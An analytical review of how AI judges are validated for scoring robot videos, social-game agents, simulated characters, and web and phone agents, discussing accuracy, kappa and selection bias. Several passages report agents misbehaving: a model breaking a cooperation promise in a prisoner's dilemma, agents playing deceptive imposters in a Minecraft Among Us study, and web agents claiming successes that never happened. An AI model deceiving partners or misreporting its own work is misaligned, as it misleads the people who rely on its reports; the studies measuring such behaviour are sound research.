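These calculations assume that the error rates stay the same, but the team measured them on real videos and then used the judge on generated ones. A generator can blur the gripper at the decisive moment or show it lifting an object it never touched. No clip in the check had faults of this kind.

The later comparison with real outcomes can't isolate the judge's errors either, because the human label describes the real run and the judge's verdict describes the generated video. If they differ, the generator may have shown the wrong outcome or the judge may have misread the right one. Human labels on the generated videos would separate these errors, since they could be compared with the real outcomes to test the generator and with the verdicts to test the judge, but *OSCAR* reports none.

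Navasardyan and colleagues describe the same step in WorldGym, an earlier project. GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on real runs from one dataset, and the WorldGym researchers then used it to judge generated runs.

When Navasardyan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 13 datasets, its balanced accuracy averaged only 0.69. It ranged from 0.54 on assembly tasks to 0.85 on a dataset where people made the robot fail on purpose. So error rates can differ widely even between two sets of real videos.

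The team's main evidence for the whole procedure is the correlation between success rates in generated and real runs. Pearson's r, which measures how close points lie to a straight line, was 0.852 across the seven policies. But r can be high even when the judge makes many mistakes. With a perfect generator and constant error rates, the equation for q gives a straight line, so r would be 1 even though the judge got 22 of 100 balanced clips wrong.

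A poor generator can also produce a high r. One version received the robot's movements as a compressed code, and its videos consistently distorted the gripper, the arm and the scene. Its r was 0.867, slightly higher than the main version's. It did worse on a second test, in which GPT-5 compared the policies' videos in 1,365 pairs. The Spearman correlation with the real ranking was 0.643, against 0.750 for the main version.

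*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.989 between its policy scores and the RoboArena leaderboard. The scores come from 4,188 generated runs, graded by a judge whose rubric is meant to keep the generator's errors out of the verdicts. That many runs makes each policy's score more precise, but the correlation is calculated from only eight policies and doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong about a single run.

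### RobotArena ∞: choosing how to average the scores

A judge of simulated runs can also use the simulator's own data. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of scenes from real robot videos and tested six policies in them. Their judge, a Gemini model, scores progress from 0 to 100 at successive points in a run.

The paper describes the judge's input in two ways. In the main text, Gemini scores frames in shuffled order, with the first frame as an example of zero progress. Shuffling stops it from giving later frames higher scores just because they come later. The prompt in the appendix also includes the layout of the objects, information about contacts, and the robot's movements so far. Contact information could help a lot, since Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges performed close to chance when success depended on whether two things were touching.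 But an ordinary camera doesn't provide contact information, so a good result with this prompt would be little evidence of how well the judge works on real footage.

Jangir and colleagues tried adding exemplars to the prompt and saw no improvement. They then compared three ways to combine the scores from one run into a single number by averaging over all frames, the final 30%, or the highest-scoring 30%. They chose the final 30% because it best matched human progress scores. This was a form of tuning to human ratings, though it didn't change the prompt.

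The invented runs below show how much the rule matters. In each, a robot has to put a carrot on a plate, and the judge scores ten frames.

| Run | Scores in time order | All frames | Final 30% | Highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly places the carrot, then drops it | 0, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 90, 30, 20, 20 | 37 | 23 | 77 |
| Starts slowly, then places it | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 50, 90, 100, 100 | 40 | 97 | 97 |
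| Places it in the last frame | 0, 0, 10, 10, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40, 100 | 28 | 60 | 60 |

The mean over all frames barely separates the first two runs, and the highest 30% gives a generous score to the run with the dropped carrot. The final 30% gives sensible scores to the first two but only 60 to the third, although that run ends with the carrot on the plate. That score would rise if the recording ran a few seconds longer.

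The paper does not report how many runs people scored, which runs they were, how closely each rule matched the human scores, or whether the team tested its choice on other runs. Choosing among only three rules leaves less room for selection bias than searching over hundreds of prompts, but a small or unusual sample could still favour the wrong rule. It is also unclear whether the team repeated the comparison with the fuller prompt.

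A second set of human judgements, separate from the progress scores used to choose the rule, gives some support to the method as a whole. Crowdworkers made 8,749 pairwise comparisons of videos, and the resulting ranking of the six policies matched the judge's exactly. Like OSCAR's correlations, though, these comparisons test averages over many runs, not the score of any one run.

### RoboJev: training the judge on labels

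*RoboJev* (October 2026) trains the judge on labelled runs instead of rewording its prompt. In Gu and colleagues' formula, this changes the model, P, rather than the context, C.

The training data contain 52,598 runs. More than half, 28,170, come from RBM-1M, which combines many robot datasets. Another 10,216 are publicly shared videos labelled by other AI models. The developer kept such a video only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave at least 90% probability to the same outcome, based on four frames. If Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged the video and disagreed, he left it out. This removes many doubtful labels but not mistakes that all the models share. To add more failures, he cut some successful runs short and paired others with the wrong instruction.

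He started from JEV-27B-VL, an open vision-language model, and trained a small set of added weights while leaving the part that processes images unchanged. For each run, training minimises

L = w × CE(y, q) + λ × a × KL(q₀ ‖ q).

Here y is the label, q the new judge's probabilities for success and failure, and q₀ the original model's. The cross-entropy CE is large when the judge gives the correct label a low probability, and w sets how much the run counts. The second term penalizes the new judge for moving away from the original model's answers. It is on for the research datasets (a = 1, with λ = 1) and off (a = 0) for the publicly shared videos and for runs from ArmnetBench, a set of tests on a low-cost arm called the SO-101. Training took about 5.5 hours on seven H100 processors.

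The table compares balanced accuracy before and after training, with the same frames and task descriptions for both models.

| Test runs | Number | Original model | RoboJev |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, all tasks | 268 | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| SO-101, only the two tasks absent from training | 80 | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| Labs and robots absent from training | 459 | 79.4% | 78.2% |

Training helped most on familiar tasks. The overall gain on the SO-101 was 7.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 11.5. These test runs came from different recording sessions than the training runs. The gain was 1.25 points on the two new tasks, or one run out of 80, and there was no gain in new labs.

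Navasardyan and colleagues found that all five older specialised judges they could compare with their starting models did worse than those models across the datasets. The penalty term may have prevented a similar decline in RoboJev. Without the term, the chance that a random success from a new lab scored higher than a random failure fell from 0.890 to 0.847, although each figure comes from a single training run.

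Using a newer general-purpose model may help as much as training. GPT-6 Astra, given only four frames per run, reached 93.3% on all the SO-101 runs and 96.3% on the two new tasks. *RoboJev* doesn't test whether a reworded prompt would have improved either model.

The test results may somewhat overstate RoboJev's accuracy, because the developer had inspected the test sets while building the model. He also tested it on 200 publicly shared videos, each from a different dataset. One person labelled the videos and found 65 too ambiguous to label as success or failure. RoboJev was right on 93.3% of the other 135, but a judge in ordinary use would have to score the ambiguous ones too.

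RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable in new labs. On the SO-101, they differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average. In new labs the difference was about 15 points, often because the probabilities were too low, so a pass mark of 0.5 may fail many good runs. *RoboJev* suggests using labelled runs from the new setting to choose the pass mark, which would not require retraining.

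## Simulated social agents: judging deception, cooperation and conversation

Social behaviour often leaves no end state that someone can check, whereas a robot's run usually does, such as a lid on a pot. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 24 games that reward both cooperation and exploitation. One is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a ten-round example, an agent promised in round 9, "I will keep cooperating to the end", and defected in round 10.

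The judge that labels messages in M3-BENCH sees the history only up to the current round, so it can record a promise but not whether the agent later breaks it. A separate calculation compares promises with later actions. Even the whole record doesn't show what the agent intended. If an agent makes a promise in round 9 and breaks it in round 10, the last round, it may have lied or changed its mind. Its prompt also tells it to maximise its own total payoff, and the opponent can no longer retaliate, which may explain why it broke the promise.

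An agent's stated reasons can reveal more than its actions. In another ten-round game, Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and then defected. The judge also scored the agent's short explanation of each choice. The self-interest score averaged 34 out of 100 in rounds 1 to 3 and 63 in rounds 4 to 9, then reached 94 in round 10. Xie and colleagues treat these as scores of what the agent wrote, since a model's explanation may not reflect how it made its choice.

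Earlier projects include SOTOPIA, a 2024 benchmark of social intelligence in interactive settings, and SOTOPIA-π, which used such interactions to train agents. Xie and colleagues describe this work as mainly concerned with outcomes or feedback for training. More recent studies ask judges to identify individual social acts, which may last a single step in a run of up to 200.

### Labelling deception in a Minecraft game

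In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of the game Among Us inside Minecraft. Two of the eight players are secretly imposters, who try to kill the six crewmates without being caught. The game alternates between a task phase, when players move around but can't talk, and meetings, when they discuss their suspicions and vote to eject someone. An imposter can therefore deceive by pretending to repair wiring as well as by lying about where it was.

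Two of the authors labelled the imposters' deceptive acts in game logs, each using categories they had developed independently. One recorded an average of 63 acts per match and the other 94, so they differed considerably in what they counted as a separate act. They then merged their categories into 23 types of act. Eleven are non-verbal, such as stalking a victim or checking for witnesses before a kill, and 12 are verbal, such as inventing an alibi.

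A doctoral student who had not seen the list later labelled five of the games using their own categories. Eight of the 23 acts reappeared among these categories, and another 11 overlapped with them or formed part of broader ones. The remaining four were rare. This is some evidence that the list describes patterns other people would notice, although matching the two sets of categories also took judgement.

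The judge, an open model called Qwen3.6-27B, reads each match in two passes. It first labels only non-verbal acts, using the full log, and then only verbal acts, using the meetings and the reasons for each vote. Splitting the work shortens each prompt and keeps the judge from confusing the two kinds of evidence. For every act, the judge must name the step and the player and quote supporting text from the log.

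The prompt also identifies the imposters to the judge. The log includes private notes on what each imposter is doing and why, for example that it is stalking a named player to set up a kill. Some of these notes are fixed templates that the software inserts whenever an imposter takes a certain action. The judge therefore does not need to work out who is lying, and often does not need to infer the intention either. Its agreement with people on these logs is poor evidence of how well it would detect deception in an agent that left no such notes.

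### Matching the labels by step

Ahn and colleagues compare two sets of labels in two ways. The first pairs each act in one set with the nearest act of the same kind, by the same player, in the other. Paired acts are true positives (TP), acts that only the judge found are false positives (FP), and acts that only the person found are false negatives (FN). They give

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The second way uses Cohen's kappa and requires the steps to match exactly. Each combination of a step and one of the 23 acts is a yes-or-no decision, so an imposter in a 40-step match has 920 decisions, nearly all of them "no". The team calculates kappa for each imposter and averages the results.

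Suppose a person and the judge label one imposter as follows.

| Act | Person's step | Judge's step | Nearest-step matching | Exact-step matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes a task | 6 | 6 | Match | Match |
| Stalks a crewmate | 14 | 15 | Match | Two disagreements |
| Checks for witnesses | 18 | None | Miss | One disagreement |
| Accuses another player | 31 | 31 | Match | Match |

F1 is 0.86 but kappa is 0.57, mainly because the judge placed the stalking one step late. An error that small hardly matters when counting acts per game, so F1 is more useful there, but kappa is better for studying what an imposter does just before a kill. Nearest-step matching can also make F1 too high. The paper gives no maximum distance between paired steps, and without one, F1 compares only how many times each labeller found each act.

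On the 48 logs, the two people had a kappa of 0.792 with each other, and the judge had a kappa of 0.709 with people. The F1 scores were closer, at 0.805 between the two people and 0.783 between the judge and people. Much of the judge's shortfall may therefore come from placing acts at the wrong step. Such errors would barely affect the study's main results, which rely on counts per game.

### Whether the judge can replace a person

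Ahn and colleagues point out that both kappas fall between 0.61 and 0.80, the range for "substantial" agreement on the 1977 scale. They infer that the judge is close enough to a second human rater to be a scalable substitute.

The band from 0.61 to 0.80 is too wide to support this. If two raters each label 32 acts for an imposter in a 40-step match, which is about the average for the author who recorded fewer, they share about 20 labels at a kappa of 0.61 and about 26 at 0.80. At the reported kappas, two people would share between 25 and 26 labels, and a person and the judge would share 23. A person would therefore have about 40% more unmatched labels with the judge than with a second person.

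The human-human and human-judge kappas may not cover the same matches. The paper says in one place that both authors labelled all 48 logs, and in another that the second author's labels were available for only 10. If the second account is right, the human-human kappa is based on 20 imposters and the human-judge kappa on 96.

The 48 logs also can't serve as a held-out set, because the two authors drew up the list of acts from them and the team used the same logs to compare five models and choose the one with the highest kappa. The runner-up, Kimi K2.5, had a kappa of 0.677, and the other three had between 0.547 and 0.609. Some selection bias is likely, though choosing among only five models limits it.

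Two further logs provide a better test. Qwen3.6-27B played in them instead of GPT-4.1 mini, the model in the original 48. Two people labelled both logs.

| Logs | Measure | Two people | Person and judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 with GPT-4.1 mini | Kappa | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.083 |
| 48 with GPT-4.1 mini | F1 | 0.805 | 0.783 | 0.022 |
| 2 with Qwen3.6-27B | Kappa | 0.827 | 0.623 | 0.204 |
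| 2 with Qwen3.6-27B | F1 | 0.834 | 0.703 | 0.131 |

On these logs, the people's agreement is in the "almost perfect" band and the judge's is near the bottom of "substantial", so the argument that relies on their sharing a band fails on the team's own data. F1 also differs clearly, so timing errors can't fully explain the gap. The exact differences are uncertain because there are only two logs, but all five candidate judges had lower kappas on them, while the people agreed slightly more.

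Ahn and colleagues made this comparison to test whether the judge favours its own model family. The lower kappa gives no sign that it does, but suggests that agreement depends on which model is playing. They then used the judge on 576 matches with imposters from six other models, none of which had played in the logs used to check the judge.

In those matches, the three most successful models faked tasks 12.6 times per game, and the three least successful 1.9 times. A difference that large is unlikely to come from random labelling errors. But each fake task comes with a generated note, and some models' notes may describe the faking more openly. If the judge relies on the wording, it will find more deception in those models. Human labels on a few matches from each of the six models would test this.

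A pooled kappa is also a poor guide to how well the judge labels rare acts. The judge labelled about 11,200 acts across 192 matches in the first experiment, and half of them were faking a task, stalking a victim or accusing another player. It labelled only 19 as attempts to sound sincere with phrases such as "trust me". Mislabelling all 19 would barely change the overall kappa, so a study of such phrases would need to check the judge's labels for them separately.

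The team could test more directly whether the model can replace a person, using labels it already has. It correlated how many times each act occurred in a match with whether the imposters won, and 48 of the 192 matches in that analysis have human labels. Calculating the correlations for those 48 matches with the human labels and again with the model's labels would show whether replacing the person changes the conclusions.

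### Repeated calls, new wording and a second judge

To guard against unreliable verdicts, Xie and colleagues have their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, score each record five times. They take the median of the numerical scores and the majority vote for labels such as "promise" or "threat". A program checks the format of each reply and allows up to two retries. If fewer than three of the five calls produce a valid reply, they keep the record in the results but flag it as low-reliability.

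Calling the judge five times corrects fewer errors than using five human raters would, because the calls share one model and one prompt and are therefore far from independent. The team also sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, to zero, so most of the five replies should be nearly identical. If the judge misclassifies a joke as a threat, it will probably do so in all five replies.

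Changing the prompt or the judge is more likely to expose such errors. The team reworded the prompts and found that the scores remained highly correlated. It also rescored some episodes with a different leading model (not named in the paper) and reached the same main conclusions. Neither check requires human labels, but two prompts or two models can produce the same mistake.

Three experts labelled 200 episodes for comparison. Xie and colleagues report "strong agreement" with the experts' consensus and say that most disagreements concerned borderline categories of message. They give no kappa, correlation or error rate for this or the other two checks. The only kappa they report, 0.82, measures agreement between two people while they were developing the 15 message categories.

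Without those figures, it is hard to know how far to trust the benchmark's main finding, that models designed for long reasoning explain their choices well but communicate poorly with other players. In a simplified poker game, GPT-5 Pro scored 92 for reasoning and 60 for communication, while GPT-5.1 scored 87 and 76. The 32-point gap between GPT-5 Pro's scores is weak evidence on its own, because the scores come from different rubrics and the judge may be stricter on one. The comparison with GPT-5.1 is better evidence, since a constant difference in strictness would affect both models equally, but it could still mislead if the judge misreads one model's style more than the other's.

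The team ran 50 episodes for each pairing of players, enough to bring the standard error of the judged scores below about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. This standard error reflects chance differences between episodes, not bias in the judge. If the judge consistently undervalues terse messages, running another 50 episodes would make the average score more precise but would not remove the bias.

### Creating the situation to be judged

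All of these judges can assess only behaviour that appears in the log. An imposter's role gives it constant reasons to deceive, but in an ordinary simulated household, hours may pass without an insult or a broken promise. A judge then has no evidence of how a character handles either.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, addressed this by letting the judge join the simulation. They used a life-simulation game about a family of five, and game designers wrote 32 criteria for the characters' behaviour. One is that a character who agrees to fetch a coffee does so. Another is that a parent responds to a child's dangerous request with a reason, a safe alternative and some warmth.

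For each criterion, the judge chooses a family member to play, usually someone who can create the situation naturally. It can look up the characters' relationships and recent conversations, but it can change the world only by talking and acting as any other character would. It plans and creates the situation, then watches what the other character says and does. If the evidence is unclear, it tries another approach. A final call to the model returns a pass, a fail or "insufficient evidence".

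The judge can spoil a test by giving away the answer, so a separate call to the model reviews each action the judge plans and can send it back for revision up to six times. For example, when testing whether a mother protects a child who is reaching for a knife, the judge may tell her that the child is reaching for it but may not warn the child, because that is the behaviour being tested. Only the behaviour of the character being tested counts as evidence, and agreeing to fetch a coffee is not enough unless the character also tries to fetch it.

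Ryu and colleagues compared this judge with two that read logs of sessions in which nobody had intervened. One read the log once, and the other could search it. All three used GPT-5.4 mini and the same scoring rules. Each judge made 288 evaluations across three kinds of character software, with three runs of each. Coverage in the table is the share of evaluations in which the judge gave a pass or a fail.

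| Judge | Coverage | Agreement with people | Human passes matched | Human fails matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the log | 56% | 33% | 73 of 114 | 12 of 144 |
| Searches the log | 54% | 40% | 58 of 114 | 46 of 144 |
| Joins the simulation | 92% | 70% | 93 of 114 | 87 of 144 |

The gain was largest for conflict, where coverage rose from about 20% to 100% and agreement from 17% to 96%. These figures come from only three criteria, but they fit the explanation that ordinary sessions rarely contain an insult or a broken promise.

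The judge in the simulation seems to improve on the judge that searches the log mostly by giving more verdicts rather than better ones. The team counts "insufficient evidence" as a disagreement whenever people gave a pass or a fail, so a judge with 54% coverage can't reach much more than 54% agreement. Dividing agreement by coverage gives a rough accuracy of 76% for the verdicts of the judge in the simulation, 75% for those of the judge that searches the log and 59% for those of the judge that reads it once. This assumes that coverage was the same for evaluations with and without human verdicts.

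The comparison may also be unfair to the log readers. The totals of 114 passes and 144 fails are the same for all three judges, which suggests that the team used one set of human labels, even though the intervening judge produced different sessions from those the others read. The paper does not explain who made the labels or which sessions they watched. If a log contained no insult, "insufficient evidence" was the right answer, yet it counted as an error. The team could separate the effect of the sessions from the effect of the judging by having the log readers score the intervening judge's sessions.

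Even the best judge was too lenient and missed 57 of the 144 fails that people gave. A judge that failed every character would have agreed with people on 56% of the labelled evaluations, more than either log reader and only 14 percentage points less than the judge in the simulation.

Extra coverage can also produce confident errors. On criteria about memory, such as whether a character later asks about a worry someone shared, the judge in the simulation gave a verdict 85% of the time but agreed with people only 33% of the time. The evidence for these criteria is spread over a long history, and a new conversation doesn't help a judge that has missed the original event. Ryu and colleagues suggest retrieving earlier events more effectively and using more targeted situations.

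Joining the simulation also changes what the scores mean. They describe how a character responds when someone insults it, not how often conflict arises in normal play or how the character behaves when nobody provokes it. Designers still need ordinary sessions to measure either of those. The method is fairly quick for testing particular situations. The judge covered all 32 criteria in about 21 minutes by running them in parallel, while a designer needed about an hour to try one situation for each criterion.

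## Web and phone agents: judges tested on large human-labelled collections

The teams described so far mostly tested judges on their own runs, often a few hundred at most. Researchers who study web and phone agents have built larger collections of labelled runs and tested many judges on each collection. Their results can help anyone tuning a judging prompt see how much the prompt matters compared with the evidence the judge receives and the judge's underlying model.

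### Experts, judges and rules on the web

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents built on four language models. The tasks came from five existing benchmarks and included shopping, posting on forums and working in office software. Six experts judged whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. A second annotator labelled one agent's runs on one of the benchmarks and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

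Web benchmarks usually score runs with a program written for each task. The table compares these programs with the most precise of the 12 judges, a GPT-4o judge whose prompt simply asks whether the actions achieved the goal. The counts are estimates calculated from the published percentages for the 1,106 test runs.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Successes passed | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
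| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 245 of 295 | 106 of 811 |
| Benchmark programs | 83.8% | 55.9% | 165 of 295 | 32 of 811 |

The judge is about 86% accurate and the programs about 85%, but they make opposite errors. The programs miss nearly half of the successes because they accept only the answers their writers foresaw. One program required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found the same problem with the test scripts of a desktop benchmark. People who checked the scripts' verdicts found no wrong passes but about 35 missed successes. In one, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the script's list of allowed names.

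None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, and Lù and colleagues conclude that judges were not yet reliable enough to select training data. But precision depends on the share of runs that succeed, which was only about 27% here. The GPT-4o judge passed 13% of the failed runs, not much more than the 10% for OSCAR's judge. If half the runs had succeeded, its precision would have been 86% at the same error rates.

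On 78 WebArena tasks, the programs and the judge both ranked the GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL agents in the wrong order. The experts counted 33 successes for GPT-4o and 26 for Qwen2.5-VL, while the programs counted 20 and 23, and the judge counted 39 and 41. The judge reversed the order because its total was 15 too high for Qwen2.5-VL but only 6 too high for GPT-4o.

The expert labels are also open to dispute. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an expert review 30 runs that AgentRewardBench labels as successes, and the expert rejected 8 of them. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. A judge that noticed this mistake and failed the run would have lower recall when scored against the original label.

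### What the web judges got wrong

Lù and colleagues describe four common kinds of error by GPT-4o judges:

- The agent misread the page, and the judge accepted its description. Asked for the item in the second row and second column, one agent opened an item from the first row and wrote that it was the right one.
- The agent claimed a success that never happened. After several failed attempts to apply a search filter, one agent wrote that it had applied it, and the judge repeated the claim.
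- The judge overlooked part of the instruction. A user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, and the judge passed a run that ended with the cereal in the cart.
- The judge misunderstood an action. One agent found a travel time but reported the task as impossible instead of giving the answer, and the judge still passed the run.

The first two errors come from trusting the agent's own text. Ma and colleagues' prompt has a rule against this, but the AgentRewardBench prompt has no such rule and doesn't define success for each task. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) adapted the AgentRewardBench judge to select training data and added a hint about success where one was available, for example that the user's comment should be visible on the post's page.

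Showing the judge more of the final page improved its precision only slightly. Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge the final screenshot, the accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements), both, or neither. Precision was 60.7% with neither, 64.5% with the screenshot alone, and 62.1% with both. In all four versions, the judge also received the agent's actions and reasoning, so its input still contained the misleading claims.

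Of the other two questions, the GPT-4o judge did much better on repetition than on side effects. It identified repetition with a precision of 80.4% and a recall of 96.9%. Repeated actions are easy to see in a list of steps. For side effects, its recall was 91.7% but its precision was only 7.7%. The experts found side effects in about 72 of the 1,106 test runs, so the judge must have flagged roughly 860. Flagging every run would have given a precision of 6.5%.

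The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, since its question about unnecessary actions that "could lead to unintended side effects" might cover almost any needless click. The experts answered a nearly identical question but evidently applied a higher standard. Prompt tuning is meant to fix this kind of mismatch, and a few labelled examples of harmless and harmful clicks might have helped, but Lù and colleagues do not report trying this.

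### Newer judges on web and desktop runs

Later judges have passed the 70% mark. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), three annotators checked a judge for agents that use desktop applications, without seeing its scores. Of 480 runs the judge had accepted, 475 were complete successes and five were partial successes. Of 480 it had rejected, 25 were complete successes. After weighting the two samples by how often the judge accepted runs, the kappa was 0.94. The runs differed from those in AgentRewardBench, so the improvement may come partly from easier cases.

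*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) provides a closer comparison because it tested newer judges on AgentRewardBench itself. The judges that write out a verdict had precision of 77–89% but recall of only 35–65%, which means they rejected too many successes. The GPT-4o judge in 2025 had instead passed too many failures.

Other judges in the test return a score, so their errors depend on the threshold. At 0.5, the small model Kev-4B was lenient, with a precision of 65.3% and a recall of 88.0%, while Jev 1.14 was strict, with a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 53.3%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* recommends choosing the threshold for the intended use, which requires some labelled runs.

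### A simple prompt on 931 phone runs

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (August 2026) introduced MobileJudgeBench, a collection of 931 runs by four phone agents on 289 tasks in 68 apps. Human annotators labelled the runs and settled disagreements by discussion. They labelled 53% of the runs as successes, so accuracy is less misleading here than it would be if a large majority of runs had the same label.

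The team compared six judging methods, each with five models. Five of the methods came from earlier benchmarks, and the team wrote the sixth as a simple baseline. The table gives the methods' accuracy in percent, with averages calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Main evidence | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.6V | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
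| Simple baseline | Up to 48 screenshots, actions | 85.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 87.7 |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, summary of steps | 84.9 | 82.8 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 87.2 | 86.1 |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, marked with actions | 80.1 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| AndroidArena | Text of actions and screen elements | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 84.7 |
| A3, sub-goals | Screenshots checked against sub-goals | 80.0 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
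| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its elements | 81.5 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| Average of all six | | 82.8 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 82.9 | 82.8 | |
| Average without A3 | | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 84.3 | 84.2 | |

The baseline reached 90.9% accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash, the highest in the table. This is probably a little worse than one careful person, because the 88.4% agreement between pairs of annotators implies that each was right on about 94% of runs, again assuming independent mistakes.

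The baseline does well partly because it gives the judge nearly all the visual evidence. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the judge saw every screenshot in the other 98.7%. A judge that relies on the last screenshot can miss a success that happened earlier. In one run, the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, and most of the judges marked the run as a failure because the folder was no longer visible.

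The prompt also addresses this problem with instructions that a task may be complete before the final step, that a corrected mistake doesn't count against the agent, and that the judge should be neither too strict nor too lenient. The team didn't test the prompt without these instructions, so their effect is unknown.

Extra stages can introduce errors. A3's second method asks a model to list the sub-goals of a task and then checks each one. If the list includes something the user didn't ask for, the judge may fail a good run. Some of the older methods were also at a disadvantage because the team had to leave out parts that needed hand-written information about each task. SPA-Bench, for example, normally starts by comparing the last screenshot with such information.

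The results therefore show that the baseline can match these pipelines as adapted, but they don't show that it would beat each one on its original tasks. With GPT-5 mini, its lead over SPA-Bench is only 0.2 percentage points, or about two runs. The team also developed the baseline and reports no held-out set, so there may be some selection bias.

### Fewer screenshots at a higher resolution

The team varied the number and size of the screenshots while trying to keep the total cost about the same. These versions of the baseline had no access to the agent's reasoning or the list of screen elements.

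| Screenshots | Resolution | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Original | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Up to 16 | 1/4 | 86.5% | 91.2% |
| Up to 48 | 1/16 | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| Up to 192 | 1/64 | 82.3% | 86.6% |

Three screenshots leave long gaps, so the increase between 3 and 16 screenshots probably reflects evidence that the judge would otherwise have missed. Hardly any runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the judge saw almost the same images at the 48 and 192 settings, but much smaller at 192. The drop of about four percentage points between those settings with GPT-5 mini is therefore mostly due to unreadable detail rather than too many images.

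The spacing of the screenshots made little difference to accuracy. Limited to eight screenshots, GPT-5 mini judged 89.6% of runs correctly when they were evenly spaced and 89.3% when the selection favoured informative moments, such as typing or switching apps. The two versions disagreed on 57 runs, and each was right on about half of them.

Adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% but did not improve Qwen2.5-VL's. Adding the list of screen elements changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point for either model.

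### Whether the method or the model matters more

The team used all 30 accuracies in the grid to estimate how much the choice of method mattered compared with the choice of model. They split the variance in accuracy into three parts: differences between the methods' averages, differences between the models' averages, and a remainder from combinations that do better or worse than those averages predict.

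| Methods included | Due to method | Due to model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Without the two A3 methods | 11% | 49% | 40% |

The shares reverse because the A3 methods are much weaker than the rest. The methods' averages range from 79.6% to 87.7% when the A3 methods are included. Dropping them narrows that range to 84.7–87.7%, while the models' averages range from 83.8% to 89.4%. A bad method can lower the average more than a bad model can, but among reasonable methods the choice of model matters more. The team presents the calculation without the A3 methods only as a sensitivity check, because it dropped them after seeing their scores.

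In this study, "method" covers both the wording of the prompt and the evidence it contains. One A3 method is weak at least partly because the judge sees only the end of the run, and rewording the prompt can't fix that. The figures therefore don't isolate the effect of wording, which is what prompt tuning usually changes.

Switching models can change which method is more accurate. With GPT-5 mini, the SPA-Bench method is 7.8 points more accurate than the AgentRewardBench method, but with Qwen2.5-VL it is 4.8 points less accurate.

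Rosset and colleagues reach a different conclusion about web agents. Their judge writes a rubric for each task, finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion, and scores the run in several stages. Judging a typical run takes about 65 model calls. On the 140 runs used to develop the judge, its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.64, compared with 0.43 and 0.33 for two older judges that also used GPT-5.2. On 106 runs from another benchmark, the kappas were 0.58, 0.36 and 0.31, in the same order.

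A pipeline may help more on web tasks because success there often depends on small facts. For example, one agent reported that a model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page it had read gave 2.8%. But the tests also favour the new judge. Annotators labelled the 140 development runs using the same guidelines that the team wrote into the prompts. They labelled the 106 further runs without seeing the new judge's verdicts, then saw each verdict with its reasons and could change their labels. Of the 34 changes to outcome labels, 33 made the label match the judge's verdict.

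The kappa of 0.58 uses the labels annotators gave after seeing the judge's verdicts. Against their first labels, the judge's kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators. Some of the changes corrected oversights. For example, one annotator had accepted an agent's choice of Porsche as the cheapest suitable one, then noticed a cheaper one in the results. The second labels may therefore be more accurate, but they aren't independent of the judge's verdicts, so they can't show that the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

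### Which measures predict a correct ranking

A benchmark needs a judge that ranks agents correctly, even if it misjudges some runs. MobileJudgeBench tested 30 judges for this on 24 agent-benchmark pairs, comparing the ranking based on the success rates each judge assigned with the ranking based on human labels. It then checked which measures of judge quality were highest for the judges that ranked best.

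| Measure of the judge | Correlation with correct ranking | Correlation with error in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | −0.79 |
| Recall | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.22 |

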